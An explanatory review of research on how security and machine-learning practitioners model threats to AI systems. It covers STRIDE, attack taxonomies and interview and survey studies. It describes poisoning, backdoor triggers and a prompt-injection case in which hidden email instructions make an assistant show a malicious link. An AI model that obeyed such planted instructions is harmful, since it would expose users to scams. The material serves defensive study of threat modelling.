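# How security expertise and organisational maturity shape threat models for AI systems

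## What a threat model is and how studies compare them

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how someone might attack a system, ideally while its designers can still change it easily. The resulting threat model is a description of what an organisation wants to protect, from which attackers, and what those attackers know, can do and want. Security engineers developed the practice for ordinary software. It now also involves machine learning practitioners, who know how a model learns and where it fails but may never have taken part in a security review. Researchers have therefore asked whether the two groups see different dangers in the same kind of system, and whether an organisation's experience changes which dangers it considers.

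### Assets and attackers

An asset is anything of value in the system that needs protection. The examples in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include credit card data, customer trust, and machine learning models together with their training data. A model can therefore be an attacker's target as well as a means of attack.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker under three headings that are standard in the field: knowledge, capabilities and goal. Knowledge covers what the attacker can see, such as some of the training data or the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves). Capabilities cover what the attacker can change, or feed in and observe. The goal is to damage availability (the system becomes useless), integrity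 (particular outputs go wrong while the rest look normal) or confidentiality (the attacker learns about the training data or copies the model).

Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows the model completely and "black-box" if the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals. Real attackers often fall between the two. They may know the type of model but not its parameters (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*).

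Microsoft asks people who write down a threat to name the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and the consequences for assets and users. "Data poisoning" on its own names a concern but leaves out these details. Many of the people researchers have surveyed or interviewed never produced a description this complete.

### STRIDE and the data-flow diagram

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat:

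- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else;
- tampering, or changing data without permission;
- repudiation, or doing something and then plausibly denying it;
- information disclosure, or leaking data to people who should not have it;
- denial of service, or crashing or overloading a system;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights the attacker should not have.

An analyst applies the checklist to a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. Rectangles are the people and outside systems at its edges (Microsoft calls them interactors), circles are processes, pairs of parallel lines are data stores, and arrows are flows between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data crosses between parts the organisation trusts and parts it doesn't.

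The analyst then takes the elements one at a time. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, sets out which threats apply to each type of element. Processes can suffer all six kinds of threat, flows and stores can suffer tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors can suffer spoofing and repudiation. Its worked example is a company that collects sales files from its salespeople. For the data flow from the sales force to the collection server, the checklist produces three threats: someone could alter the figures in transit, read them, or knock the server offline.

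Analysts can miss threats to anything the system diagram leaves out. The first diagram in that example shows nobody reading the database, because the customer never mentioned a reader, so an analyst who accepted it would never ask who might misuse the reports. Similarly, if the diagram of an AI system starts at the finished model, it leaves out the training data, and analysts may not consider that someone could tamper with it. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for such reviews, therefore tells reviewers to count training data stores, and the machines that host them, as part of the system.

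The checklist's usefulness also depends on who uses it. Microsoft recommends it for novices who might otherwise overlook a whole category, but warns that it can miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch.

### Attacks on the model itself

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, rather than attacks on the computers and accounts around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference list of these attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts them partly by the stage at which they happen. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code. After deployment, an attacker can alter the inputs or, with query access alone, send requests and study the answers.

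| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data to damage the model | A way to change some of the training data |
| Backdoor | Poisons the model so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears | A way into the training data, and later a way to submit an input with the trigger |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output | Control over an input; some versions also need to see outputs or the model itself |
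| Membership inference | Works out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data | Queries and their answers |
| Model stealing | Copies what a model does by querying it, without the owner's consent | Queries and their answers, often in large numbers |
| Prompt injection | Places text in a language model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions | A chance to type to the model, or to plant text in something it will read |

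A team using STRIDE goes through the parts of a system and works out what could happen to each. The attack list from Vassilev and colleagues instead covers what an attacker can access at each stage of a model's life cycle. It leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to conventional security taxonomies, so a team that used only this list would miss stolen passwords.

People fit the attacks into STRIDE in different ways. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a proposal for adapting the checklist, classifies contaminated training data as tampering. Marshall and colleagues liken poisoning meant to ruin a dataset to a denial-of-service attack, and poisoning aimed at particular outputs to a machine with a hidden intruder on it. Two respondents can therefore put the same attack in different categories, and a study that compares their answers by category could mistake this for a difference in the attacks they have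 in mind.

### An illustration: one fraud detector, two descriptions

This example uses an invented bank, which runs a model that scores every card payment and blocks the suspicious ones. When a shop sends a payment, the scoring process looks up the account's history in a database and sends back a decision. Human analysts review blocked payments and label them as fraud or genuine. The labels go into a training store, which the bank uses to build a new model every month.

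With STRIDE, the team checks each part of the diagram for six kinds of threat. A thief could pose as the cardholder (spoofing), or a customer could deny a payment they made (repudiation). Someone on the network could read card numbers (information disclosure) or change an amount (tampering). An attacker could flood the scoring service so that no payments go through (denial of service), or gain administrator rights (elevation of privilege) and raise the threshold for blocking. A dishonest employee could edit the stored training data, which is also tampering.

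The team may well leave out a fraudulent payment that breaks no rule. The thief has working card details, uses the normal channel, alters nothing in transit, and picks amounts and times that the model scores as genuine. STRIDE prompts the team to write down the stolen identity, but not to ask how the thief tailors the payment to the model.

That payment comes first with the attack list because it is evasion, which Lunghi and colleagues treat as the critical attack in fraud detection. They describe a crude version in which a criminal with enough stolen cards tries many transactions, loses some cards to blocking, and learns which transactions get through. They also explain that evading fraud detection is harder than fooling an image classifier because a transaction can't have a negative amount and the model usually judges patterns across many past payments, which a thief can't change.

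Poisoning seems unlikely by comparison. Fraudsters generally have no access to the training set, and even a large group would struggle to inject enough transactions to shift a model trained on a bank's daily volume. Planting a backdoor would be difficult for the same reasons. Model stealing matters mostly because a thief could practise on the copy before attacking the original. Membership inference would reveal little more than that someone is a customer of the bank, and prompt injection doesn't apply unless the bank adds a language model, for example to summarise payment references for the analysts.

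This second description omits the flooded server, the intercepted card numbers and the stolen administrator account. The only clear overlap is the dishonest employee, whose actions the first team records as tampering and the second as poisoning. Even there, a security engineer would ask who can write to the database, while a machine-learning engineer would ask how many false labels it takes to change the model's decisions. If a researcher scored the teams on the number of attacks on the model they listed, the second team would rank far above the first. Counting ordinary security threats instead would reverse the ranking.

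### Kinds of expertise and kinds of maturity

"Expert" can refer to three kinds of knowledge in this literature: security knowledge (ordinary computer security), AI knowledge (how to build and use models), and AI-security knowledge (attacks on models). Someone with either of the first two may lack the third. Marshall and colleagues wrote their guidance because, in their experience, the skills of security engineers and data scientists typically do not overlap.

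In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about each kind of knowledge separately. About 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. Only 18% reported both security and AI-security knowledge, so about half of those who knew security did not claim to know the attacks on models. These are self-reports, and the team recruited partly in an online community for a tool that tests models against attacks, so the 28.7% is probably high for the industry as a whole. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a small interview study, included a short test of machine-learning knowledge and asked participants to rate their familiarity with attacks. They knew machine learning but knew few of the attacks well.

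An organisation's maturity can refer to its use of AI or to its security processes. AI maturity is how far its use of AI has progressed. Grosse and colleagues measured this in a 2022 survey with one question about the status of AI projects. The answers ranged from evaluating use cases to having had models in production for more than five years, which only 5.7% of respondents chose. Security maturity is how established and repeatable an organisation's security processes are, such as whether it reviews every new product before release or only those that someone is worried about. A hospital group may have run such reviews for twenty years and be trying out its first model, while a young AI company may have long used models but have no routine security reviews. Readers therefore need to know which kind of maturity researchers measured to interpret a finding about "mature" organisations.

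### Concern, lists of threats and attacker access

*ISADM* (2025), a proposal for combining several security frameworks, observes that the vocabulary of threat modelling varies with the setting and the assumptions of whoever uses it. The empirical studies use "threat model" and "threat perception" for at least three different measurements.

Concern is how relevant or worrying a respondent rates an attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) measured it by asking respondents how concerned they would be, from 1 to 5, about each STRIDE category in machine learning. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences without naming it and offered four answers from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". They also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training, to see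 whether people would rate anything highly. Respondents rated it significantly lower than the real attacks, though some still reported high concern. Respondents may also be rating something other than the attack described. Five of the replies that dismissed evasion referred to the training data, which evasion does not change.

A list of threats is what people produce when asked to find threats, with or without a method. Researchers can count the entries or check them against a reference. For example, in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) checked the output of three methods designed with AI in mind against a well-known top ten of risks for language-model applications. The score then depends on the reference as well as on the people, because a real threat that is missing from the top ten earns no credit.

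Attacker access is what an outsider can read, change or query in a deployed system. In their 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners whether third parties could access the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model. Practitioners who are familiar with the product can answer these questions without having an opinion about attacks.

In the 2022 survey, two of these measures gave very different results for the same people in one sitting. Before describing any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to name the most pressing security challenges in their work. The answers mentioned poisoning seven times and model stealing once. Later, with descriptions of the attacks in front of them, 69 people gave reasons why poisoning was relevant and 45 did so for model stealing. Recognising a danger is much easier than recalling one, so a study that used only the open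 question would report that practitioners hardly think about model stealing, even though many rate it as relevant once it is described to them.

Concern about an attack can also differ from outsiders' access to the system because respondents judged attacks in different ways. Some considered whether anyone could carry out the attack, and the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the data. Others considered the damage, such as lost intellectual property, a breach of privacy law or a biased model. Someone who judges by damage can rate an attack as very relevant to a system that no outsider can access. Access probably depends more on what the company sells than on what anyone fears, because a firm that sells predictions has to let customers submit inputs. The 2023 study's finding that outsiders' access does not vary with respondents' security knowledge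 is therefore compatible with a survey in which knowledgeable people worry more.

### The statistics in later sections

A rank correlation measures whether two things rise together. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each answer with its rank, so it suits scales such as "low, medium, high" where the gaps between steps have no fixed size. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no consistent trend) to 1 (the same order). With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks. Suppose five firms rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on AI maturity and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on number of defences. The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, though this does not show that maturity caused the firms to have more defences.

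The Mann–Whitney U test compares two groups. It pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first gave the higher rating, with ties counting half. The 2022 survey had 40 respondents who reported AI-security knowledge and 99 who did not, which makes 3,960 pairs. If knowledge made no difference to the ratings, each group's count should be about 1,980.

Real counts rarely match the expected number exactly, so studies report a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were really no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. This does not mean the finding has a 95% chance of being true, and a difference can have a tiny p-value but still be too small to matter.

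The usual threshold of 0.05 becomes unreliable when one study runs many tests. In their 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues tested seven background factors against eight features of AI systems, or 56 combinations. If no real relationships existed, about three of the 56 tests would still look significant by chance at that threshold, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 94% if the tests were independent. They therefore divided 0.05 by 56, a method called the Bonferroni correction, and accepted only p-values below about 0.0009. This stricter threshold makes weak but real relationships easy to miss. Small groups have the same effect, even without a correction. The 2022 survey found no significant difference in concern about membership inference between 18 healthcare workers and the other participants, but could not rule out that the test had missed one.

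Percentages are also less precise when the sample is small. Grosse and colleagues estimated a margin of error of about six percentage points for their 271 respondents. The same calculation gives about 19 points for 28 participants, the size of a fairly large interview study. Both figures assume a random sample, but Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts.

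## Microsoft's interviews with security and machine-learning staff in 28 organisations

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people who build models and people who handle security at 28 organisations. Grosse and colleagues credit Microsoft, through this paper, with the first study of which attacks on models worry companies in practice. The interviews took place before companies began selling products built on large language models, so respondents described older kinds of systems, such as a financial company's tool for recommending products to its customers.

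### The organisations and the interviews

Kumar and colleagues studied only organisations with "relatively mature" investments in machine learning and included no startups. A few of the organisations had built their business around AI. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, ten were small or medium-sized, and most of the 28 operated from the United States or Europe. Kumar and colleagues do not explain how they found these organisations or whether any refused. Microsoft sells machine-learning services, so its customers may be over-represented.

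Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, five worked in healthcare and four were government bodies. Two were in consulting, two were in banking, and six other fields, from publishing to agriculture, had one each. These counts add up to 29 rather than 28, and one quotation comes from a large retailer, a sector missing from the list. These small errors matter less than the makeup of the sample. By the authors' count, 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, so they probably knew more about attacks than the average company using machine learning.

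At each organisation, Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Depending on the organisation's size, the two roles belonged to separate teams, the same team or one person. Every organisation was familiar with the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's method of building security checks into each stage of writing software, though the larger ones followed it more formally. Sixteen built their models with toolkits such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, ten used a ready-made online service from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and two built their systems from scratch.

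### The attack each organisation feared most

The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks and asked each respondent to pick the one that would affect their organisation most. The list came from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue that the study's lead author had written with colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard. The catalogue also notes whether the attacker in each case breaks the usual rules about who may access a system.

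| Attack | Votes in 2020 | Does the attacker break access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | No |
| Model stealing | 6 | No |
| Model inversion (recovering private data from a model's answers) | 4 | No |
| Backdoor | 4 | Yes |
| Membership inference | 3 | No |
| Evasion | 2 | No |
| Evasion with a physical object, such as printed glasses that fool face recognition | 0 | No |
| Reprogramming a model to do a different task | 0 | No |
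| A malicious provider recovering a customer's training data | 0 | Yes |
| Tampering with a model while a customer downloads it | 0 | Yes |
| Exploiting ordinary flaws in the software around a model | 0 | Yes |

The votes also add up to 29, which the authors do not explain.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, it began posting abuse within 24 hours because users had sent it abusive messages, and Microsoft suspended it. A financial technology company in the study cited Tay to explain why it feared inappropriate recommendations. The interview may have encouraged this, since the catalogue uses Tay as an example of poisoning. Other respondents gave reasons closer to their own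 business. The retailer worried that someone might reverse-engineer its proprietary algorithm, and a bank wanted to protect the client and employee data in its models but had no plan for doing so.

Poisoning's lead over model stealing, by ten votes to six, is weak evidence of a real difference in concern. If the two attacks were equally popular among the 16 respondents who chose one or the other, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The ranking also depends on how the catalogue divides the attacks. Model inversion and membership inference both expose training data, and together they received seven votes, one more than model stealing. Adding model stealing gives 13 votes for attacks that extract information, against 14 for poisoning and backdoors combined. The counts do not clearly support the authors' conclusion that organisations care most about attacks that could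 breach privacy.

A single vote also hides second choices. Evasion would have received only two votes even if every other organisation had ranked it second. The authors noticed that evasion with physical objects "resonated" with respondents but received no votes, perhaps because none of their organisations made things like cars or drones. Zero votes therefore can't show that respondents considered an attack unlikely or harmless.

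The interviewers asked about damage, but not about whether outsiders had the access to cause it. Of the 29 votes, 25 went to attacks that, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues, require no conventional break-in. However, the list did not include phishing, stolen passwords or conventional break-ins to the company's network. The ranking therefore shows which attack on a model worried respondents most, but not whether any of these attacks worried them as much as ordinary crime.

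### What each role expected of others

All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but Kumar and colleagues found that the emphasis was still on traditional security. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and called attacks on models "futuristic". Spearphishing is sending a fraudulent message written for a particular victim, and "the box" is the computer.

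Many security analysts also expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against manipulation already. The researchers attributed this to the analysts' experience with conventional software, where they could assume that a library from a company the size of Google or Facebook had been through security testing. That assumption fails for attacks on models because the weakness comes from what the model learned. A toolkit with no programming errors can still produce a model that gives the wrong answer to a carefully altered input. Of the three toolkits, only TensorFlow had consolidated security guidance with links to tools for testing models against attack.

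Some organisations left the problem to their suppliers. One respondent used machine learning as an online service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms. A provider can do some of this work, but it may not know how a wrong answer would harm the customer, or who can add records to the customer's training data.

The paper gives less detail about the people who build models. One machine-learning engineer did not expect any system to be immune from "spoofing", apparently meaning fooling the model, and wanted to know how it would perform under attack and what the worst outcome would be. The engineer lacked the information needed to plan for attacks. Security staff were not the only people who thought of new attacks in terms of old ones. In their separate work on the catalogue, Siva Kumar and colleagues often saw software developers and lawyers interpret machine-learning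 failures as familiar software attacks, such as data theft.

The analyst who put phishing first may also have been right. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew on an exercise in which Microsoft staff attacked the company's own machine-learning systems, and concluded that access control and permissions remained the most important protection. Apruzzese and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers rarely need the mathematical methods that researchers study. They looked at web pages that had got past a machine-learning phishing detector and found simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo. Those tricks are still evasion, so an analyst who watched only for malware would miss them. The analysts are more open to criticism for assuming that someone else had already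 secured the model.

### Whether the two roles gave different answers

Kumar and colleagues do not report the data needed to tell whether security staff fear phishing while model builders fear poisoning. They do not separate the votes by role, and they present their other counts by organisation. They do not explain how two people arrived at one vote, or whether the extra vote came from a pair who disagreed. Their claim about toolkits refers to "many" analysts, but they give no number and no matching figure for developers. Where one person did both jobs, there was no second view to compare.

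The contrast between the roles comes mainly from how the authors organised the rest of their paper. They list gaps in the tools for securing machine learning, and assign those in development and deployment to developers and those during an attack to incident responders. The lists are the authors' analysis of who needs which tool, not a record of what each group said it feared.

Not comparing the answers within each pair was a missed opportunity to test directly whether interviewees' backgrounds affected what they said. Two people from the same organisation usually describe the same systems, so a difference between their answers is more likely to come from their backgrounds than from what their employer does.

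Microsoft wrote in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) that security analysts "generally believe" the risk to machine learning is a futuristic concern. That goes further than the evidence in the study, which quotes one analyst to that effect. The interviews do indicate that both analysts and developers were poorly prepared. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, and neither analysts nor developers knew what to expect when an attack came. Developers later told Mink, Kaur and colleagues, in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), that machine-learning and security teams worked in isolation, which would make it easier for each to assume that the other had dealt with the problem.

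### Defences, staff and size

Of the 28 organisations, 22 (79%) told Kumar and colleagues that they did not secure their machine-learning systems, and three said they did. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. Kumar and colleagues also describe the 22 as lacking the right tools, which is a slightly different claim, since a company can have tools and not use them. Their introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which seems to count the three unclear answers as a no. Microsoft repeated the higher figure, and Anderson cited an unnamed recent survey's figure of "almost 90%", which is consistent with it.

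Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. This is the study's main evidence on organisation size, and it is weak. Between 18 and 22 of the 28 organisations were large or governmental, depending on how many of the four government bodies had more than 1,000 employees. If size and government status made no difference, the chance of all six coming from that group would be between 5% and 20%. Large employers also have more people to assign, so their readiness may reflect their budgets more than a different view of the threats. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between an organisation's size and the number of defences it had.

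The study can't show whether maturity changes which threats an organisation considers. Kumar and colleagues chose only organisations with fairly mature machine learning, so they couldn't compare them with less mature ones. Security maturity did vary, with larger organisations having more formal processes, but they did not report whether those organisations chose different attacks.

### What changed after 2020

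Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning that security analysts could use alongside ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attacks they already had from MITRE, a US non-profit. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations. They wrote it mainly for security analysts and copied ATT&CK's layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. Microsoft also reported that attackers combine phishing with attacks on models, so analysts would need to consider both.

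Some of the 2020 findings held up in the 2022 survey. Poisoning was again the most feared attack, and respondents were still very concerned about traditional security. Grosse and colleagues could not confirm that practitioners saw attacks on models as futuristic, but they noted that the two studies were two to three years apart.

The attacks that received no votes look more serious now. In October 2026 an attacker distributed a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that many AI developers build into their software. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that users downloaded the package about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. The attacker didn't need to know how a model learns. They got in with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally exposed months earlier and never cancelled, and within hours they were trying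 stolen passwords and keys on Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they could access.

Prompt injection does not appear among the 11 attacks. It became a practical concern when companies connected language models to email, databases and other tools. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a later Microsoft paper that Siva Kumar co-wrote, gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant show the user a malicious link. In 2020 a security analyst would probably have recorded this as phishing and a model builder as a manipulated input, and each description leaves out part of the attack.

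## Interviews with machine-learning developers who have little security training

Kumar and colleagues interviewed both security analysts and model builders in 2020 but reported more about the analysts. Three other studies concentrated on the builders. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022) and asked them to draw their systems. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed 83 practitioners online for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what stops them from defending their models. None of these studies had a comparison group of security specialists, so they describe how developers reason about attackers but can't measure how much security training would change that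 reasoning.

### How the researchers asked about attacks

Bieringer and colleagues, who released an earlier version of their study as *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, used drawings to study developers' mental models of attacks, meaning their internal pictures of how attacks work. Each participant described a current project and drew its pipeline, the steps from collecting data to running the finished model, on a shared digital whiteboard. Participants then added any threats they could think of and explained what the attacker would want. After that, the interviewers gave them short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference, and asked them to add the relevant ones in a different colour.

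The colours separate the threats participants thought of themselves from those they recognised after a prompt. One participant had marked several attacks before seeing the descriptions, while another had marked none.

Fourteen of the 15 participants returned a questionnaire about their background. Twelve had studied machine learning, and on average they answered 6.6 of eight test questions correctly, compared with about 2.7 expected from guessing. Six had studied some security, but only two of them had attended lectures on it. Only one person claimed to be fully familiar with any attack on models.

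Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, and paid $89 per interview. Their advertisement did not mention security. The interviewers first asked about participants' work and how they learned new things, to see whether anyone brought up security unprompted. Questions about adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks on models, came last, and the interviewers defined the term only after asking what participants already knew. Some had confused it with generative adversarial networks, an unrelated technique for producing realistic images and other data.

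Boenisch and colleagues ran their survey from July to October 2020 and advertised it on social media and in machine-learning groups on LinkedIn and Reddit. Ninety-four people completed it, and removing the students left 83. In the questionnaire, they explained four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and 14 protective practices, and asked respondents which ones they knew and which they had dealt with in their own work. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, a later paper, incorrectly describes the study as interviews with 72 people.

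### Treating attacks on models as break-ins

Bieringer and colleagues report two main features of developers' mental models. One is that developers blur the boundary between ordinary security and attacks on models. Several participants started to explain an attack on a model and ended up describing a break-in.

| Attack under discussion | What a participant thought the attacker would have to do | What the attacker needs |
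|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Find out how the company deploys the model and which keys it uses | A way to submit an input |
| Membership inference | Log in to the company's computer and manipulate data | Queries and their answers |
| Poisoning | Get through Google's cloud infrastructure | A way to change training data, for example by uploading some as a user |
| Backdoor | Get a malicious Python module into the company's software | A way into the training data, and later a way to submit the trigger |

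The answer about backdoors is more reasonable than it looks, because "backdoor" is also an ordinary security term for a hidden way into a program. The malicious LiteLLM package was much closer to what this participant described than to a poisoned model. The other three answers have a more serious problem, because they leave out attackers who use the product in the normal way. A developer who thinks this way will rely on passwords and access controls, which don't stop people who already have permission to use the product.

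However, participants did not treat the two kinds of threat as the same. The researchers labelled each passage of the interviews by topic and checked which topics came up together. Eleven participants talked about data breaches and three about membership inference, but the two topics coincided only twice. If participants had cared only about losing data, and not about how, the overlap should have been larger. Model theft and code theft did tend to come up together, in six cases.

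Mink and colleagues found similar confusion in a data engineer whose company offered its models through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests and receive answers. The engineer thought evasion was possible only if someone got deep enough into the company's internal systems to change its data. Evasion requires far less access. Without knowing how the model worked, an outsider could send an input through the API, look at the answer, and keep changing the input slightly until the model gave the answer they wanted. Changing the company's stored data is closer to poisoning, so the engineer had judged the danger of evasion to be small based on the conditions for a different attack.

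A data-science manager in banking overlooked the risk that a client could be an attacker. The manager worried most about data breaches and expected the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models. But the company had already given clients access to submit inputs and receive predictions. Because the models were trained on sensitive financial data, a dishonest client could send many queries and use the answers to learn about that data. The security team could limit the number of queries, but reducing what each answer reveals would mean changing how the developers train the model or what it returns.

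Both threat models were wrong about who could attempt an attack, but Mink and colleagues did not attack either system. They describe the engineer's system as "unknowingly vulnerable", which they infer from outsiders' access to it. Whether an attack would be worth the effort depends on details they don't give, such as how much information each answer contains and how many queries a customer can send.

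### Seeing the model as part of a larger system

Bieringer and colleagues also found that developers think about whole workflows, whereas academic research on attacks usually looks at one model in isolation. Six of the 15 developers described several models or pipelines within one project, and five described the machine learning as part of a larger product. One said the company's models were "chained one after the other", so a wrong answer from an early model could affect the later ones.

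A drawing of the workflow is useful for threat modelling because it already has much of what a security engineer would put in a data-flow diagram. One participant marked the input and output of the pipeline as places where an attack could start, and suggested two attackers: a competitor who corrupts the labelled data, and a customer who sends the API a great many queries. Both suggestions are the start of a proper threat description, since each includes an attacker and a way in.

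Other participants struggled to be specific at this level. When the interviewers asked one of them to describe a threat in detail, the participant said threats were "everywhere", both internal and external, which is too vague a basis for choosing a defence.

The people Mink and colleagues interviewed often knew only their own part of the workflow. Some data scientists did not know how their company collected its data or whether anyone had checked it, and a data engineer did not know what the modelling team would do with it. An attacker plants a backdoor during data collection but uses it after the model goes into service, so someone who sees only one of those stages can't describe the whole attack. Bieringer and colleagues' participants may have differed because they all worked for companies with fewer than 200 staff. More than half were also managers, who would normally see more of a project.

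### Defences, and doubts that anyone would attack

In 13 of the 15 interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, participants mentioned ordinary defences such as encryption, passwords or sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment). In eight of those 13, they also mentioned defences specific to models. Participants in the other two interviews mentioned no defences.

Probably even fewer than eight people were deliberately protecting a model. The researchers counted anything that would make an attack harder, and developers often did these things for other reasons. Three had people checking the model's work but did not think of this as security. Another retrained a model on cases where its predictions were uncertain, to improve it. Three used models whose decisions they could explain, but only one did so as a defence. Developers who had protection without knowing it might remove it without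 realising that they were making an attack easier.

Boenisch and colleagues found the same preference for familiar methods. Up to half of their respondents had used measures such as access control and data cleaning. Far fewer had used methods designed to protect models or stop them from revealing training data.

Seven of the 15 people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or ability to attack their model. One, who worked in healthcare, could not see what anyone would achieve by fooling it. Another, whose product let users upload images, knew that some might try to misuse it but did not worry about poisoning because the company had not seen much of this so far. Participants took it for granted that someone would try to steal a password, and did not express similar doubts about other ordinary threats.

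Some of these doubts may be correct, since an attack with no conceivable benefit deserves a low priority. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been unconcerned because harmful attacks on models were rare. Not having seen an attack is a weaker reason for doubt, particularly if nobody is looking for one. Mink and colleagues found no participant who monitored a model for attacks.

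One participant in the earlier study, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen attacks in which criminals committed partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in an AI system or the processes around it. The criminals probably did not know that researchers had a name for what they were doing. A developer who imagines the attacker as a scientist with an elaborate method could easily overlook such criminals.

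### How much developers knew about attacks

Boenisch and colleagues combined their survey answers into an awareness score using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for an underlying quantity that could explain why people who know one item on a list tend to know others. They kept the 13 of 18 items that fitted well enough, which were the four attacks and nine of the protective practices. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 for the least aware respondent to 1 for the most aware. The median was 0.389.

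This figure can't show that awareness was low, although the paper describes it that way, because the score only compares respondents with each other. Factor scores average zero by design, and in this survey they ran from −1.55 to 2.21. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 puts the average respondent at 1.55/3.76, or about 0.41, and a group of experts only could produce the same number. Better evidence of low awareness is that 24% of respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks, even after being given a short explanation of each, though more than half had heard of attacks like these.

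People who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to have higher scores (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.005 after correction for the number of tests). People who built their own models or tools also scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. In a Mann–Whitney comparison, the builder had the higher score in about 66% of pairs. Boenisch and colleagues found no significant effect of academic degree, company size or whether the respondent worked with personal data.

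The contents of the score may partly explain its link with experience. The score includes ensemble learning (combining the predictions of several models), which developers routinely use to improve accuracy. It omits adversarial training, a well-known defence in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs, because that item did not fit the statistical pattern. An experienced developer could therefore score higher without having considered attackers.

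Formal education appears to have contributed little. Only 30% of respondents had learned about the security of models at university, while 73.5% had learned through practice. Three people told Mink and colleagues they had studied the subject at university. All three could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in detail. Bieringer and colleagues also found that what people had studied did not predict how well they reasoned. One participant who reported high knowledge of attacks on models wrongly associated poisoning specifically with neural networks. Another, who reported no knowledge of security, correctly explained that someone could steal a model by sending it 100,000 images, collecting the results and building their own model from them.

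In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 65% of respondents rated securing their models as important or very important, but this rating had almost no correlation with their awareness score (0.07). Grosse and colleagues did find a link between AI-security knowledge and concern about particular attacks. Boenisch and colleagues asked about importance in general, and they told respondents in the introduction that the survey was about security, which may have encouraged people to give the answer that sounded responsible.

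### Three barriers inside companies

Mink and colleagues studied why so few developers defend their models. Of their 21 participants, nearly half had not heard of attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place. The researchers grouped the causes into three barriers.

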